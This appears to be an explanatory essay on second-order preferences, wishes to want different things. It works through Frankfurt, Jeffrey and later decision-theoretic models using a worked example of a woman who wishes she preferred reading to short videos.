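# Wishing to Have Different Preferences: What Such Wishes Mean and How to Respect Them

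## What it means to wish for a different preference

People have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may wish that cigarettes held no appeal, and a student who finds mathematics dull may wish to find it absorbing. Philosophers mostly call such wishes second-order desires, economists tend to call them second-order preferences, and some AI researchers call them meta-preferences. All three groups have to work out what the person wants, because the same words can express a wish for some result, such as better health, or a wish to care about different things.

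Smoking is the standard example. According to the CDC's *Adult Smoking Cessation*, about two thirds of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and roughly half made an attempt, but only 8.8% succeeded. Suppose one of them says "I wish I didn't want cigarettes". She may be worried about her lungs, in which case she wouldn't mind craving cigarettes for the rest of her life if they were harmless. Or she may hate being controlled by a craving, in which case making cigarettes harmless wouldn't help.

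A workaholic's wish to be less driven to work is harder to interpret. In *Second order preferences*, a summary of a paper linking the philosophy of such wishes to psychology, Liu argues that a workaholic's urge to work probably comes from valuing hard work until it became a habit, rather than from enjoying it. So the preference this worker wishes away may have begun as a considered one. The worker might just want evenings at home, regardless of how they feel about work, or might want work to matter less to them even if their hours stayed the same.

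People who wish to be kinder could mean that they want to treat others better, which they could start doing tomorrow, even if grudgingly. They could also mean that they want to do it gladly. In the two studies behind *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, 1,818 participants described one change that would make them more moral, and they most often named greater compassion, but the question presupposed a moral change. When 800 people in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* reported how much they wanted to change each of many traits, they wanted to change compassion, honesty and fairness less than anxiety, sociability and productiveness.

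Suppose a woman named Ana spends her evenings watching short videos on her phone and says, "I wish I preferred reading." Many real people would say something similar. *Most Americans want to read more books. We just don't* (Limbong, 2025) describes an NPR/Ipsos survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which a majority enjoyed reading and wanted to get better at it. Kansas Public Radio (2025) reports that 51% had read a book in the past month, while about 80% had watched streaming services or short videos or used social media. The same survey suggests that phones aren't always what keeps people from reading more. The most common reason people gave was "other life activities", and self-described readers were also more likely than non-readers to consume other media. Ana's case is simpler because she has the evening free and chooses the videos.

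### Preferences, desires and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, and subjective because it belongs to somebody. If Ana prefers videos to reading, it does not follow that videos are better, and she may herself believe that reading is the better way to spend an evening.

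A desire needs only one object. Ana can desire both to watch videos and to read, and her preference then concerns which of the two ranks higher. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes several theories. On the most widely held one, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Others explain desire mainly in terms of pleasure, or of how good a thing seems to the person. Which of Ana's desires is stronger can depend on the theory. Her desire for videos is plainly stronger if strength means power over action, but her desire to read might be stronger if strength means how good the thing seems to her.

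A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning a number u to each possible outcome, so that u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling or squaring a set of positive numbers does not change what they represent. Such a function requires preferences that are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). To represent how much a person prefers one thing to another, decision theorists look at preferences among gambles. They set the utility of a gamble equal to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, which makes the differences between utilities meaningful.

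Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. In the modern sense, utility only summarises a ranking, so a higher utility for videos does not mean that Ana enjoys them more.

People have also long disagreed about what preferences are. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without any reference to states of mind. On that approach, Ana prefers videos because she chooses them, and her remark about reading is another behaviour to explain. Those who hold that preferences are states of mind can treat the remark as a report, possibly a mistaken one, of something her choices alone would not reveal.

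A first-order preference ranks actions or outcomes, as Ana's preference for videos over reading does. A higher-order preference is about one's own preferences. Taken literally, Ana's wish is a higher-order preference, since she would rather prefer reading than prefer videos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives less familiar examples, such as a malevolent person who would prefer not to prefer evil actions and a daydreamer who would prefer not to prefer what can never come about. Higher-order preferences are formally ordinary, because most philosophers let preferences range over states of affairs, and Ana's preferring reading is a state of affairs.

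### Frankfurt's account of second-order desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of wishing for a different preference in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*). Frankfurt wanted to know what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Pomona College's course notes on the essay introduce it with a puzzle. If freedom means that nothing stops you from doing what you want, then a smoker who lights up is free, but what if the smoker wishes not to want the cigarette?

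Frankfurt begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. A person has many of these at once, and most never lead to action. Frankfurt calls the one that actually moves the person to act the person's will. The will differs from an intention, because someone can firmly intend to work and still go out when the desire to work is weaker.

A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. A person may want only to have a desire, or may also want to act on it. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a physician who treats narcotics addicts and believes he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to feel a real inclination to take the drug, not just an imitation of the sensations, but he does not want to take it. His desire to abstain may be wholehearted, and he may take precautions so that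 he cannot get the drug once the craving arrives. Giving him the drug would not satisfy any part of his wish, because wanting to want the drug does not imply wanting it.

Compare a man who wants the desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. It would not satisfy him to have that desire sitting among his others while he stares out of the window. He wants it to win. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition: wanting a certain desire to be one's will. And here, unlike in the physician's case, Frankfurt thinks an inference does go through. The man can coherently want his desire to work to prevail only if he already has such a desire. (A footnote allows for possible exceptions, such as an admirer who wants to share his hero's motives without knowing what they are.)

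Ana is probably unlike the physician, since few people who say what she said are merely curious about how it feels to long for a book. If she wants the desire to read to win on ordinary evenings, she has a second-order volition, and by Frankfurt's argument she already wants to read, but that desire loses to others. This could be false of Ana, because a person might wish for a taste they don't have at all.

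Frankfurt argues that second-order volitions distinguish persons from other creatures. He calls a creature without them a wanton. He thinks all nonhuman animals with desires and all very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can be clever and can deliberate about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on.

Three addicts fill out the scheme. All of them have the same physical addiction, and all will take the drug.

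- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to be his will. He fights and loses. Because he sides with one desire against the other, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own.
- The wanton addict may have exactly the same two conflicting desires. He takes neither side, so whichever desire is stronger, he has neither won nor lost.
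- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade he would take steps to renew it.

Frankfurt understands free will as the freedom to have the will one wants. The unwilling addict lacks this freedom, and so does the willing addict, because his craving would prevail whatever he thought of it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, which restates the essay as a series of definitions, explains this by requiring that a person's second-order volitions help determine what moves them. The willing addict's second-order volition agrees with his craving but plays no part in making him act on it. Frankfurt still holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for it, because he has made the craving his own.

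A second-order volition need not involve struggle. Frankfurt observes that some people are kind without effort when they want to be, while others find themselves acting out of nastiness when they wanted to be kind. A second-order volition also need not rest on a moral judgement, and a person can even form one capriciously. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) traced the capacity to form these volitions to a more elementary ability to stand back from what is going on in one's own mind, observe it, and approve or disapprove.

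Critics dispute how much these attitudes matter. Watson argues that a higher-order desire is just another desire, with no special authority, and Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, denies that such desires explain which wants people ascribe to someone's true self. Frankfurt's distinctions are useful whoever is right, but they do not settle what Ana means, because they concern what she wants to be moved by, not her reasons.

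Those reasons make a large difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes someone lying awake while a drunken reveller shouts in the street. He wants to yell, but he also wants not to act on that desire, because yelling might bring rocks against his window. This second-order desire is instrumental, meaning that he wants it satisfied as a means to something else. The entry presents this as the typical case. If he also wants to be civil and tolerant for its own sake, keeping quiet is no longer just a means, because it is itself an instance of being civil. Ana could be in either position. She might want to prefer reading because she thinks readers sleep better and know more, or because loving books is part of the person she would like to be.

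### Why the interpretation matters

*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) opens with a quarrel in which Ji's wife is upset about the undone dishes. Ji asks why she didn't tell him to do them, and she answers that he should want to do them. A husband who thinks she only wants clean dishes will wash them and not understand why she is still annoyed. Ji's formal model therefore separates what an evaluator wants to happen from what she wants a choice to reveal about the chooser's preferences.

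A friend of Ana's can make the same mistake. If Ana wants to know more history, the friend might recommend a good documentary, and that would be enough. If she wants to love reading, the documentary won't help, and offering to lock her phone away might not either, because it would get her to read the book without making her like it more. The friend might also mistake a passing complaint for a settled ambition and start a book club that Ana then dreads.

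The stakes are higher for a doctor, because two smokers may use the same sentence to express different wishes. A smoker who fears for her lungs may be content with anything that cuts the risk, even if the craving remains. One who hates the craving would consider that a failure, so her doctor should try a treatment that reduces it.

The problem is larger in policy, because a government cannot talk to each smoker. Economists usually judge whether a policy makes people better off by what those people choose. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that data on second-order preferences could refine those judgements, because they carry information about what people value and who they wish to become. The argument is strongest if the people surveyed were describing who they wish to become. If they were mostly worried about illness, their answers would support a safer product at least as well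 as a measure meant to weaken the desire to smoke.

The problem is most acute for a preference learner, a system that infers what a person wants from choices, ratings or words and then acts on the result. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner imagines one that would respect how people want to grow as well as what they currently like. Suppose the app on Ana's phone is a preference learner. If it considers only what she watches, it will offer more videos. If it treats her remark as a plain statement of taste, it may offer her many novels that she never opens. If it treats the remark as permission to change her tastes, it could spend months trying to do so when she only meant that she had stayed up too late.

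## Setting out the possible meanings of the wish

"I wish I preferred reading" can mean at least five things, and some notation helps distinguish them. Let o be what happens on one of Ana's evenings, and let p be the preference that guides her when she sits down after dinner. In names like "outcome reading", "reading" means an interpretation of her sentence, so we call an evening she spends with a book a "book evening" and the alternative a "video evening".

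### The outcome reading

On the outcome reading, Ana cares only about how her evenings go. Her utility function has the form U(o), and p does not appear in it. She can still value one preference above another, but only for what it would lead her to do:

value of p = the sum, over every possible o, of P(o | p) × U(o)

Here P(o | p) is the probability that o happens if she has preference p.

Suppose a book evening is worth 10 to Ana and a video evening is worth 6. With her present preference, she reads one evening in ten, so her average evening is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If her preference changed so that she read nine evenings in ten, the average would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The change would add 3.2 per evening, so she should accept it if its drawbacks amount to less than that.

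Those numbers must represent more than the order of Ana's preferences, so we have to base them on her preferences among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this method to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. With only two outcomes, 10 and 6 would show only which one Ana prefers, so we need a third, such as an evening stuck in a waiting room, which we rate 0. Rating a video evening at 6 then means that Ana would be indifferent between a certain video evening and a gamble with a 60% chance of a book evening and a 40% chance of the waiting room.

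The outcome reading needs a gap between how Ana now ranks her coming evenings, which U represents, and what she will be inclined to do when each one arrives, which p represents. Because of this gap, Ana can value books more highly and still pick videos nine times out of ten. That would be a contradiction if U summarised what she does after dinner. The gap is a familiar one, since Ana would choose the book if she could make a binding choice at breakfast. Even an economist who defines preference by choice can make sense of this, because the decision at breakfast also counts as a choice.

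Now suppose Ana can buy a lock that shuts her phone in a drawer and guarantees a book evening. The lock gives her 10, while the change of preference gives her 9.6, because even with her new preferences she would lapse one evening in ten. So on the outcome reading the lock is better than the change, and if the lock were free, she would have no reason left to want different preferences. But the difference is only 0.4, and if the lock were a nuisance to use, that could easily outweigh it.

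All of these sums use Ana's present utilities, even for evenings after the change. Her later self might rate a book evening at 12 and a video evening at 2, and would then think the change had done her far more good than she expected. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) addresses the general problem of how to choose when one's utilities are going to change. Ana's present utilities are the right ones for working out what she means now, since her present self is making the wish.

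### The higher-order reading

On the higher-order reading, Ana also cares about which preference she has, so her utility function takes the form U(o, p). The simplest version adds a bonus h to every evening on which she has the preference she values:

U(o, p) = U(o) + h if p is the preference she values, and U(o) if it is not

If h is 5, the change now gives 9.6 + 5 = 14.6. The lock still gives 10, because it gets her the book but leaves her wanting the videos. Any h above 0.4 would put the change ahead of the lock, so Ana would only have to care slightly about her own preferences, at least when the lock's results are this close to the change's.

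The idea that people can care about more than the result is familiar in the theory of choice. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. Ana may care whether she picks the evening's book or the lock in effect picks it for her, even if both evenings look identical to an observer.

It is less clear what earns the bonus. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the model behind the quarrel over the dishes, distinguishes three complaints a wife could have. She may be upset because the dishes are dirty, because her husband chose not to do them, or because he dislikes doing them even when he does them willingly. Ana's wish divides in the same way. Apart from wanting book evenings, she may want to choose the book while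 the phone is within reach, or to love books. A burst of willpower would satisfy her wish to choose the book, but not her wish to love books.

Ji's formula covers the wish to choose. Let A be the menu, the set of options open to Ana, and let x be the one she picks. The value of picking x from A is then

u(x) + v(x) − v(r(A))

where u measures how good the outcome is, v is her ideal ranking (how she thinks she ought to rank the options), and r(A) is a reference option against which she judges her choice. When the menu has only one item, that item is its own reference, the last two terms cancel, and only u(x) remains. Ji calls this a vacuous choice. The phone lock produces exactly such a menu, so it earns Ana 10 and nothing for how she chose.

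When both options are available, the result depends on the reference, meaning the option she judges herself against. Suppose her ideal ranking gives books 5 and videos 0. If the reference is the worst option, picking the book gives her 5 points of pride and picking videos has no effect. If it is the best option, picking the book has no effect and picking videos gives her 5 points of guilt. The table applies each version to her average evening.

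| What Ana cares about | Present preference | Changed preference | Phone lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 6.4 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Outcomes, plus having the preference she values | 6.4 | 14.6 | 10 |
| Outcomes, plus pride in choosing the book | 6.9 | 14.1 | 10 |
| Outcomes, minus guilt over choosing videos | 1.9 | 9.1 | 10 |

The row for guilt is the surprising one. Ana cares there about what her choices say about her, and yet the lock wins by more than it does when she cares about outcomes alone. The reason is that the lock removes every chance of disgracing herself, while the change leaves one evening in ten on which she still would. So it would be a mistake to assume that anyone with a higher-order preference must favour a change of heart over a restriction. (Buying the lock is also a choice, and Ana might feel proud of it. The table leaves that out.)

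Ji observes that people feel little or no pride in an obvious choice, such as choosing safe drinking water over polluted water, and more when they live up to an ideal against expectation. In the version of the model that captures this, the reference depends on what the chooser would be expected to do. Suppose Ana came to like books so much that nobody, including her, expected her to pick anything else. She would then earn no pride from picking one and would lose 5 for an occasional lapse, and the 14.1 in the table would drop to 9.1. In that case, she valued winning a struggle, and a complete change of taste would end it. Someone who wants the pull of the phone to disappear has nearly the opposite wish, although both care about being moved by what they value.

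### The conflict reading

On the conflict reading, Ana has two first-order preferences that disagree about her evenings, and she happens to be voicing the one that favours books. These preferences correspond to two utility functions, U₁(o) and U₂(o), neither of which depends on p. Let U₁ assign the values already given, 10 for a book evening and 6 for a video evening, and let U₂ assign 3 to a book evening and 8 to a video evening. The change of preference then raises the average utility of an evening from 6.4 to 9.6 under U₁ but lowers it from 7.5 to 3.5 under U₂.

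Whether the change is good for Ana now depends on how much weight each side gets. If the bookish side has weight w and the other side 1 − w, the gain is 3.2w − 4(1 − w), which is positive only when w is above five ninths. This calculation also assumes that a point of U₁ is worth as much as a point of U₂, and it is hard to see what would establish this. Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's is difficult in a similar way.

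The conflict reading is easy to confuse with the outcome reading, since in both cases Ana says one thing at breakfast and does another at night. On the outcome reading, she has a settled ranking of the evenings, and her inclination after dinner is merely an obstacle to it. On the conflict reading, she has no settled ranking, and the inclination also counts, perhaps for good reason. Ana may have a tiring job and need an hour in which nothing is asked of her. At nine in the evening, she might tell a friend, just as sincerely, that she wished she could stop feeling she ought to read.

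The lock leaves the desire for videos in place and frustrates it every evening, while the change weakens the desire itself and so reduces the frustration. The change sounds kinder, but someone who thought the desire had a fair claim to be satisfied might object to weakening it and prefer the lock for that reason.

Some people think that all wishes of this kind express a conflict. An argument for this view came up in the comments on "Value evolution", a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Someone had said they could not even coherently state the idea of values getting better. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether they would at least grant that people can have preferences about how their values change. For example, he would not want an antagonist to alter his values, but would be content for them to change because he had thought for a long time and decided he valued something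 different.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that a preference about how one's values should change only shows that one has conflicting values. In his view, the person consciously puts more weight on one preference and unconsciously puts more on another. He gave the example of people who say they wish they could eat less, who consciously want less food but physically want more.

A reply pointed out that the two were using the word "way" differently. The commenter meant the direction of a change, and Christiano meant the means by which it comes about. The reply agreed with the commenter about direction. Nobody can consistently hold that they should come to value eating more fish, because anyone who wholeheartedly preferred that would already be eating more fish. But a person can consistently want to eat more of whatever would be recommended by good nutritional studies they haven't yet seen.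 They can identify a process that might improve their present values without being able to name a flaw in them. The reply limited this claim to instrumental values and to terminal values (things valued for their own sake) that are inconsistent with each other.

The distinction between direction and means defeats the claim that every preference about changing one's values reveals a conflict. A person at peace with herself could still object to being brainwashed. The argument about fish is weaker. It assumes that what someone wholeheartedly prefers will show up at once in what they eat, which the outcome reading denies. Ana can rank evenings with a book first without reservation and still reach for the phone out of habit. Counting the habit as a value would restore the conflict, but then every tic and craving would also count as a value, and we would learn very little from the claim that the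 wish reveals conflicting values.

### Wanting to be corrected, and saying the expected thing

The nutritional studies suggest a fourth meaning. Ana may want her preferences to follow information she doesn't have yet. Her wish would then be "I wish I preferred whatever I'd prefer if I knew more, and I suspect that's books."

Suppose she has hardly opened a book since school. She thinks there is one chance in four that an evening of reading would be worth 10 to her and three chances in four that it would be worth only 4. The expected value of reading is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5, which is less than the 6 she gets from videos, so she sensibly watches videos. If she found out the truth before settling into a habit, she would read if books were worth 10 and watch videos otherwise, which would give her 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 on average. Finding out is therefore worth 1 point per evening.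 A lock that made her read every evening regardless would give her an average of 5.5, which is worse than leaving her alone.

So a friend who pushed this Ana towards books, thinking she wanted that, would harm her by her own standards, while a friend who lent her three very different novels would help. Learning the truth would also leave her basic values unchanged. A walker who hears that the left-hand path is flooded comes to prefer the right-hand one, but her character stays the same.

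The fifth possibility is that Ana doesn't want anything to change. Her remark may just follow a social norm, as when people say they must have someone over for dinner. If everybody at the table has been discussing novels, "I wish I preferred reading" is a polite way of admitting that she has nothing to add. If a book evening is worth only 4 to her and a video evening 6, acting on her words would lower the average value of her evenings from 5.8 to 4.2.

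Shame is harder to interpret, because it can be sincere and painful without involving any desire to read books. Suppose Ana would rate a video evening at 9 without shame, but shame lowers that to 6, and she rates a book evening at 7. If she watches videos on nine evenings in ten, her average evening is worth 6.1. If her preferences changed so that she read on nine evenings in ten, the average would rise to 6.9. If she kept her current habits but lost the shame, it would rise to 8.8. The most helpful response might be to tell her that many sensible people spend their evenings the same way.

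That advice could also be badly wrong. Someone who feels ashamed of being cruel usually has good reason to, and talking them out of the shame would not help them. Shame sometimes reflects what a person values, which supports the higher-order reading, and sometimes comes from other people's expectations. Ana may not know which kind hers is. She may believe that preferring books is good and mistake this belief for a wish to prefer them.

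### Whether the two main readings collapse into one

A sceptic could argue that the higher-order reading is a case of the outcome reading, because Ana's mind is part of the world and what happens on an evening includes what she wants during it. We can define a fuller outcome as a pair (o, p), where o is what she does and p is the preference she has while doing it. Then U(o, p) is just a utility function over fuller outcomes, and the value of a preference is the expected utility of the fuller outcomes it would bring about, which is the formula for the outcome reading.

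This redescription is always mathematically possible, though it is safer to let p rank only evenings, because if p ranked the fuller outcomes it would have to rank pairs that contained p itself. But it leaves every number in the table unchanged. The lock still gives Ana 10, and a change that earns her the bonus still gives 14.6. She still differs from a woman who wouldn't mind which preference she had so long as the evenings were the same. The useful test is therefore whether Ana's utility varies with p when o stays fixed, and applying it requires deciding beforehand what belongs in o. If o may contain anything, the outcome reading is compatible with whatever Ana says or does, and a friend who learned that it was correct still wouldn't know whether to offer her the lock.

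Deciding what belongs in o is hard, mostly because of enjoyment. The lock scores 10 only if a book evening is just as good when Ana has no alternative. But she might spend it fidgeting and thinking about her phone, making the evening worth only 7. The change would then score higher, 9.6 to 7, even with no bonus for her preference. Ana would want to prefer books because people enjoy what they prefer, and enjoyment is an outcome in the ordinary sense. So choosing the change over the lock would not prove that she has a higher-order preference.

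One way to separate the outcome reading from the higher-order reading is to list the effects of having p, such as enjoyment, calm and better sleep, and call them e. If U(o, e, p) is the same for every p once o and e are fixed, then Ana wanted the preference for its effects and the outcome reading is correct. If U still varies with p, she wanted the preference itself. This test would probably move a fair number of wishes from the higher-order reading to the outcome reading, since many people who say they'd like to love books, running or vegetables would be satisfied if the activity became pleasant.

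Ji offers a more formal way of separating the two. If a person's rankings of choices satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one way to split their utility into a part for outcomes and a part for preferences. The baseline is a vacuous choice, one with a single option. The value of the outcome is what Ana would get from a book evening with no alternative, and anything beyond that when she picks the book freely is the value of the choice. So the distinction can be drawn even when a single utility function covers everything. By construction, however, no preference can have value when there is nothing to choose between, so the method fits a wish to choose well but not a wish to love something. If Ana came to love books and then locked her phone away, she would score 10 on this method, but 15 with the simple bonus for having the preference.

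Even if we grant the sceptic's point about notation, the two readings differ in what could replace the new preference. On the outcome reading, anything that produced the same evenings would do just as well, such as a lock, a broken phone or a strict flatmate. On the higher-order reading, nothing could replace it, because having the preference, or acting on it, is part of what Ana wants.

The difference is clearest when the new preference can't affect her evenings. Suppose her employer sends her for a year to a remote station with a phone and no books. On the outcome reading, coming to prefer books before she left would have no value, or negative value if it made her miserable. With a bonus of 5 for merely having the preference, it would still be worth 5 every evening. Very few people would want to spend a year longing for books they couldn't get, unless they were as curious about the longing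 as Frankfurt's physician was about the craving. This suggests that people with a higher-order wish mostly want to act on the preference they value, and that the bonus h should be counted only on evenings when that preference moves them to act.

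## Checking whether the wish is coherent

In most of the cases so far, Ana rated book evenings above video evenings, so it made sense for her to want an inclination to match. Suppose instead that, after thinking it over, she ranks videos first. Counting everything she can think of about the evenings themselves, a video evening is worth 8 to her and a book evening 3. She reads one evening in ten, which gives her an average of 7.5. If she came to prefer books and read nine evenings in ten, she would average 3.5, which is 4 points less per evening by her own current ranking. Yet she still says "I wish I preferred reading." Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person could mean this.

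### Jeffrey's reluctant smoker

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that decision theory should have room for such people. In "Preference among Preferences", published in 1974, he modelled a reluctant smoker as someone who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. If S stands for "he smokes" and A for "he abstains", two things are true of this smoker:

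S Pref A

(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)

Moutafakis explains in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences* (1987) that Jeffrey treats "Pref" as a connective, which joins two sentences into a longer one, as "and" does. "He prefers smoking to abstaining" is a sentence, so it can stand on either side of another "Pref" to express a second-order preference. Repeating this step gives preferences of the third order and beyond.

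That makes the second line grammatical. To give it a value, Jeffrey could draw on the decision theory he had developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which people rank propositions, meaning claims that can be true or false. The desirability of a proposition X is the average utility of the ways the world might be if X is true, weighted by how likely each one then is:

des(X) = the sum, over every possible world w, of P(w | X) × u(w)

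Desirability measures how welcome the news of X would be. Ana can prefer a sunny Saturday to a rainy one although she has no control over the weather, and "Ana will prefer books next year" is a claim about the world just as "Saturday will be sunny" is. (The claim has to be about next year, or at least about something she doesn't already know. Desirability is undefined for a proposition with no chance of being true, and Ana knows what she prefers tonight.)

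The older theory of the statistician Leonard Savage has no obvious place for such a claim about Ana's own preference. Jeffrey contrasts the two theories in *Frameworks for preference* (1974). In Savage's theory, people rank acts, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. For example, taking an umbrella yields "dry but encumbered" whether or not it rains.

If Ana's having the new preference is one of Savage's states, the theory gives her no ranking of it, because his agents do not rank states. If it is an act, she has to be able to perform it, and people can't usually adopt a preference just by deciding to. It fits best among the consequences, but Savage counts every assignment of consequences to states as an act, including those nobody could bring about. One of these would make Ana a happy reader even in states where she has lost all capacity for enjoyment.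 With enough work, a modeller can usually avoid such problems by redescribing the states and consequences. Jeffrey's approach avoids them without this work, because it treats the agent's acts and preferences as more facts about the world.

Jeffrey's approach also has an awkward consequence, which is that someone can prefer to have a preference without having any reason to produce it directly. Suppose Ana prefers videos to books because she is overworked, and would prefer books if she were rested. The news that she will prefer books next year would be good news, because it would mean that she had found an easier job. So in Jeffrey's sense she can prefer to prefer books, yet have no reason to take a pill that would give her a taste for books without the job. A friend who tried to change her tastes would be mistaking a sign of the easier job for its cause.

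### The argument that a rational agent must prefer her own preferences

In a 2018 article in *Noûs*, the philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo argues that Jeffrey's model fails. He grants that an unwilling addict seems to have preferences she does not identify with. But he argues that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If so, Jeffrey's two lines cannot both be true of a rational smoker.

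What follows is a reconstruction of how such an argument can run, and its assumptions may differ from his. It takes for granted that Ana judges a preference as she judges anything else, by how good things would be if she had it. It also needs four assumptions about her:

1. The ranking by which she judges her evenings is also the one that moves her to choose.
2. Two evenings that she spends in the same way are equally good, whichever preference she has.
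3. Her preference is connected to the rest of the world only through her choices.
4. She knows what she values.

If Ana chooses by her own ranking, she gets the option she ranks highest on whatever menu she faces. Choosing by a different ranking could never get her an option she ranks higher. She doesn't know which menus she will face, but a ranking that never does worse on any menu can't do worse on average. And if there is some chance of a menu on which the other ranking would lead her to choose something she likes less, her own does strictly better on average, so she must prefer to keep it.

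The argument survives if Ana sometimes lapses, as long as her preference still makes the preferred evening more likely. In her case,

des(preferring videos) − des(preferring books) = (0.9 − 0.1) × (8 − 3) = 4

The first bracket is how much more often she would watch videos if she preferred them, and the second is how much better she thinks those evenings are. Both are positive, so their product is too. The only exception is a preference that would never affect a choice, such as one between two dishes nobody will ever offer her, and she could be indifferent about having that preference.

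This reasoning is valid, so someone who accepts all of its assumptions needs another explanation of what troubles the unwilling addict. Pérez Carballo ends his article by considering two related explanations. One can also reject an assumption, which is more useful for interpreting Ana. If her wish is sincere and she is rational, at least one of the four assumptions is false of her, and we can learn a good deal about what she means by finding out which.

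### When judgement and inclination differ

For most people who make such wishes, the first assumption is probably the false one. "Prefer" can refer to the ranking Ana would give on reflection or to the inclination that moves her after dinner, and the argument works only if the two coincide. In the earlier example, she rated a book evening at 10 and a video evening at 6 but still reached for the phone. The same formula then gives

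(0.9 − 0.1) × (6 − 10) = −3.2

The preference that motivates her is now worse by her own standard, and she can rationally want to be rid of it. This supports the outcome reading, because she wants a new inclination in order to have the evenings she already ranks higher.

A practical reason for wanting to lose a preference does not rule out the higher-order reading, since the person may also hate having the preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a call for research on how AI may alter what people want, gives the example of people with sexist or racist instincts that they desire not to have. A manager with such an instinct may want to lose it so that he hires fairly. He may also be ashamed of it, even in a year when he hires nobody.

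We can also doubt whether the reflective ranking is the one that counts. The LessWrong post *Stanovich on CEV* discusses the psychologist Keith Stanovich's work on how well a person's preferences fit together. (CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to have AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) On the post's account, the smoker's wish to prefer abstaining can become a motive that competes with his desire to smoke. If the wish is another competing motive, we are close to the conflict reading, and the formula has no single set of utilities to work with.

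The same discussion raises the worry that someone may only think it good to believe that smoking is bad, and mistake this for a preference about preferences. It suggests asking whether smoking actually is bad. That is a sensible question for the smoker, but it won't tell anyone else what his wish means, because smoking would damage his lungs whether his wish was real or adopted from other people.

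### When the preference itself has value

Now keep the first assumption and drop the second. Ana still rates an ordinary video evening at 8 and an ordinary book evening at 3, but an evening on which a love of books moves her to read earns a bonus of 6. Her full ranking is then:

| Kind of evening | Value to Ana |
|---|---|
| Reading because she loves books | 9 |
| Watching videos | 8 |
| Reading reluctantly | 3 |

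Tonight she doesn't love books, so she would read reluctantly, which she values at 3, compared with 8 for watching videos. But if she came to love books, her average evening would be worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.9, compared with 7.5 now. She prefers videos to books and would prefer to prefer books, as in Jeffrey's model, and these two preferences don't contradict each other.

This way out supports the higher-order reading, but it requires a large bonus. When we compared the change with the phone lock, a bonus above 0.4 was enough to favour the change, because Ana already rated books higher. Here the bonus has to make up for evenings that she thinks are worse, so nine tenths of it must exceed 4, and the bonus must be at least about 4.5. She would have to care about what moves her almost as much as she cares about the whole difference between a good evening and a poor one. That is easier to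 believe of somebody who wishes to be more compassionate than of somebody who wishes to like novels.

A defender of the argument could fairly reply that this Ana doesn't rank videos first, all things considered. Reading out of love is at the top of her list, and she has no wish to change the list. She prefers the preferences she has if her "first-order preferences" include everything in the table, but not if they cover only what she does with her evening. Jeffrey's smoker is possible on the narrower use and may be impossible on the wider one, so some of this dispute is about words. Ji avoids it by defining the higher-order preference through exchanges. In that model, to like the preference for books is to value willingly giving up videos for a book more than willingly giving up a book for videos.

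### When the world responds to the preference

The third assumption fails whenever somebody can detect a preference and reacts to it. In an example from MacIntosh's *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), you govern a nuclear power and want as little harm as possible to anyone. An enemy will attack unless you intend to retaliate. But once an attack has come, retaliation would only add to the harm, so with your present preferences you wouldn't retaliate, and the enemy knows that.

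David Gauthier holds that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to carry it out, even though doing so makes things worse by your own standard. Mark Vorobej argues that intending to retaliate is irrational because retaliating would be. MacIntosh proposes that before any attack, you should come to prefer retaliating for its own sake, because having this preference is meant to deter the attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating is consistent with what you then want.

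The proposal depends on separating why a person acquires a preference from what the preference is for. We usually think it rational to come to prefer something because it is good, because it resembles things we already value, or because it would help us get them. MacIntosh adds that having the preference may help us get them, even if the thing preferred would not. You would acquire the preference for retaliation as a means of deterrence, but you would then want retaliation for its own sake. If you wanted it only as a means, you would stop wanting it as soon as deterrence failed, and the enemy could foresee that.

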